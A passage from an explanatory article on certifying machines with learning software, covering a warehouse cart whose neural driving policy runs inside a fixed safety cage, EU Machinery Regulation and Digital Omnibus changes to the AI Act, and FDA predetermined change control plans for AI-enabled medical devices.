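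The narrower reading seems to fit the text better, but Intertek's concern about the risk is reasonable. A frozen network can fail on an unfamiliar image just as a changing one can. However, engineers can reproduce the frozen network's failure later because the network has not changed.

Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission had released four chapters of its own guide by November 2026. One covers parts of section 1.2.1, but the editors had not yet fully agreed on the drafts about AI safety functions. The finished guide won't be legally binding.

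A manufacturer can avoid much of the uncertainty by keeping machine learning out of the cage. If a laser scanner and a fixed formula ensure the safety function, the cage is outside the disputed category on either reading, though the product may need outside assessment for other reasons. The rules on movement space and record-keeping would still apply to a cart whose driving policy evolves.

#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

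Until mid-2026, machinery was also due to come directly under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. Manufacturers objected to following two laws for one machine. In PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the German machine makers' association VDMA argued that machine safety was already strictly regulated, including where machines use AI.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, largely gave them what they wanted. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the press release on its provisional agreement with Parliament under 6 May 2026. According to the European Union's published text, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council approved the law on 29 June, and the two presidents signed it on 8 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 24 July as the publication date and 27 July as the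 date the law took effect.

The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from one list of product laws in the AI Act to another. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products covered by laws on the first list. For products covered by laws on the second, most of those rules take effect only through the product's own law. The Commission must therefore add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission must adopt them early enough for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

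That is also the new date for high-risk AI in products that remain on the first list, so machinery doesn't get a longer wait. For about 18 months, though, manufacturers will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation without knowing the final AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards on AI aren't yet available under that regulation, but its essential safety requirements still apply in full. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards from the AI Act once those exist.

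The new requirements may not apply to the cart's driving policy. They will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component, and the amended definition of that term includes a component whose failure endangers people. A manufacturer could argue that a failed policy endangers nobody because the cage stops the cart. That argument depends on the third sub-claim in the safety case, and it doesn't work for falling loads.

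### Approving a range of updates in advance

Medical software, such as the program that recommends doses for sepsis, often has no physical limit for a cage to enforce. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has therefore concentrated on the process for changing the software. In 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software.

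A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one, and the device must keep its intended use. For example, a company whose software reads medical scans might get permission to retrain it for more scanner models, provided each version reaches a stated accuracy on a separate set of images.

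A similar plan for the cart might look like this:

- **Permitted changes:** new routes and speeds within the listed aisles, using the same sensors and type of neural network.
- **Excluded changes:** the cage, the brakes, heavier loads and any new area.
- **Method:** every policy goes through the update gate, passes the whole safety list, and performs no worse than the first approved policy on fresh cases.
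- **Impact:** the plan states what could go wrong with each permitted change and how the operator would notice and reverse it.

The Machinery Regulation also benefits manufacturers who foresee updates. However, a manufacturer that is allowed to assess itself may be the only one to have examined its list of future changes, whereas the FDA reviews the plan before the device is sold. The FDA's method gives an assessor more to check, but it makes for a slower start and requires a new application whenever a useful change falls outside the plan.

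Approving updates in advance makes safety depend more on the tests. If the tests miss a type of failure, the manufacturer can follow the plan exactly and still release one bad version after another. A plan also works best for separate releases, so the manufacturer of a cart that learns continuously would have to put frozen copies of its software through the tests.

### Whether certifying the cage is enough

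One view is that existing standards are inadequate for systems that change, because most assume a finished design, as Chance and colleagues found. After an update, a certificate may describe a version of the system that is no longer in use, and it could make people more confident than they should be.

The opposite view is that if the cage's proof holds for every policy, an assessor can certify the cage once and ignore the updates. Hobbs and colleagues come close to this position. It is also more practical, because no authority could examine 50 carts every week.

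Each is right about a different part of the cart's case. Certifying the cage settles the first two sub-claims, which concern the most serious harm, for as long as the hardware and software stay the same. Existing standards are enough for this, without a new theory of learning systems. But the other three sub-claims depend on where the new policy drives, what it carries and how well someone is watching, so a certificate for the cage can't cover them. For dosing software, those three would be nearly the whole case.

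A sensible arrangement would certify the cage once, approve a bounded range of updates, and require a named person to renew the expired claims before each release. The assessor can then check a sample, and could usefully ask to see the last few updates the gate rejected and what the engineers did about them. If the gate has rejected nothing in a year of weekly updates, the policies may all have been good, but the assessor should plant a faulty one and see whether the gate rejects it.
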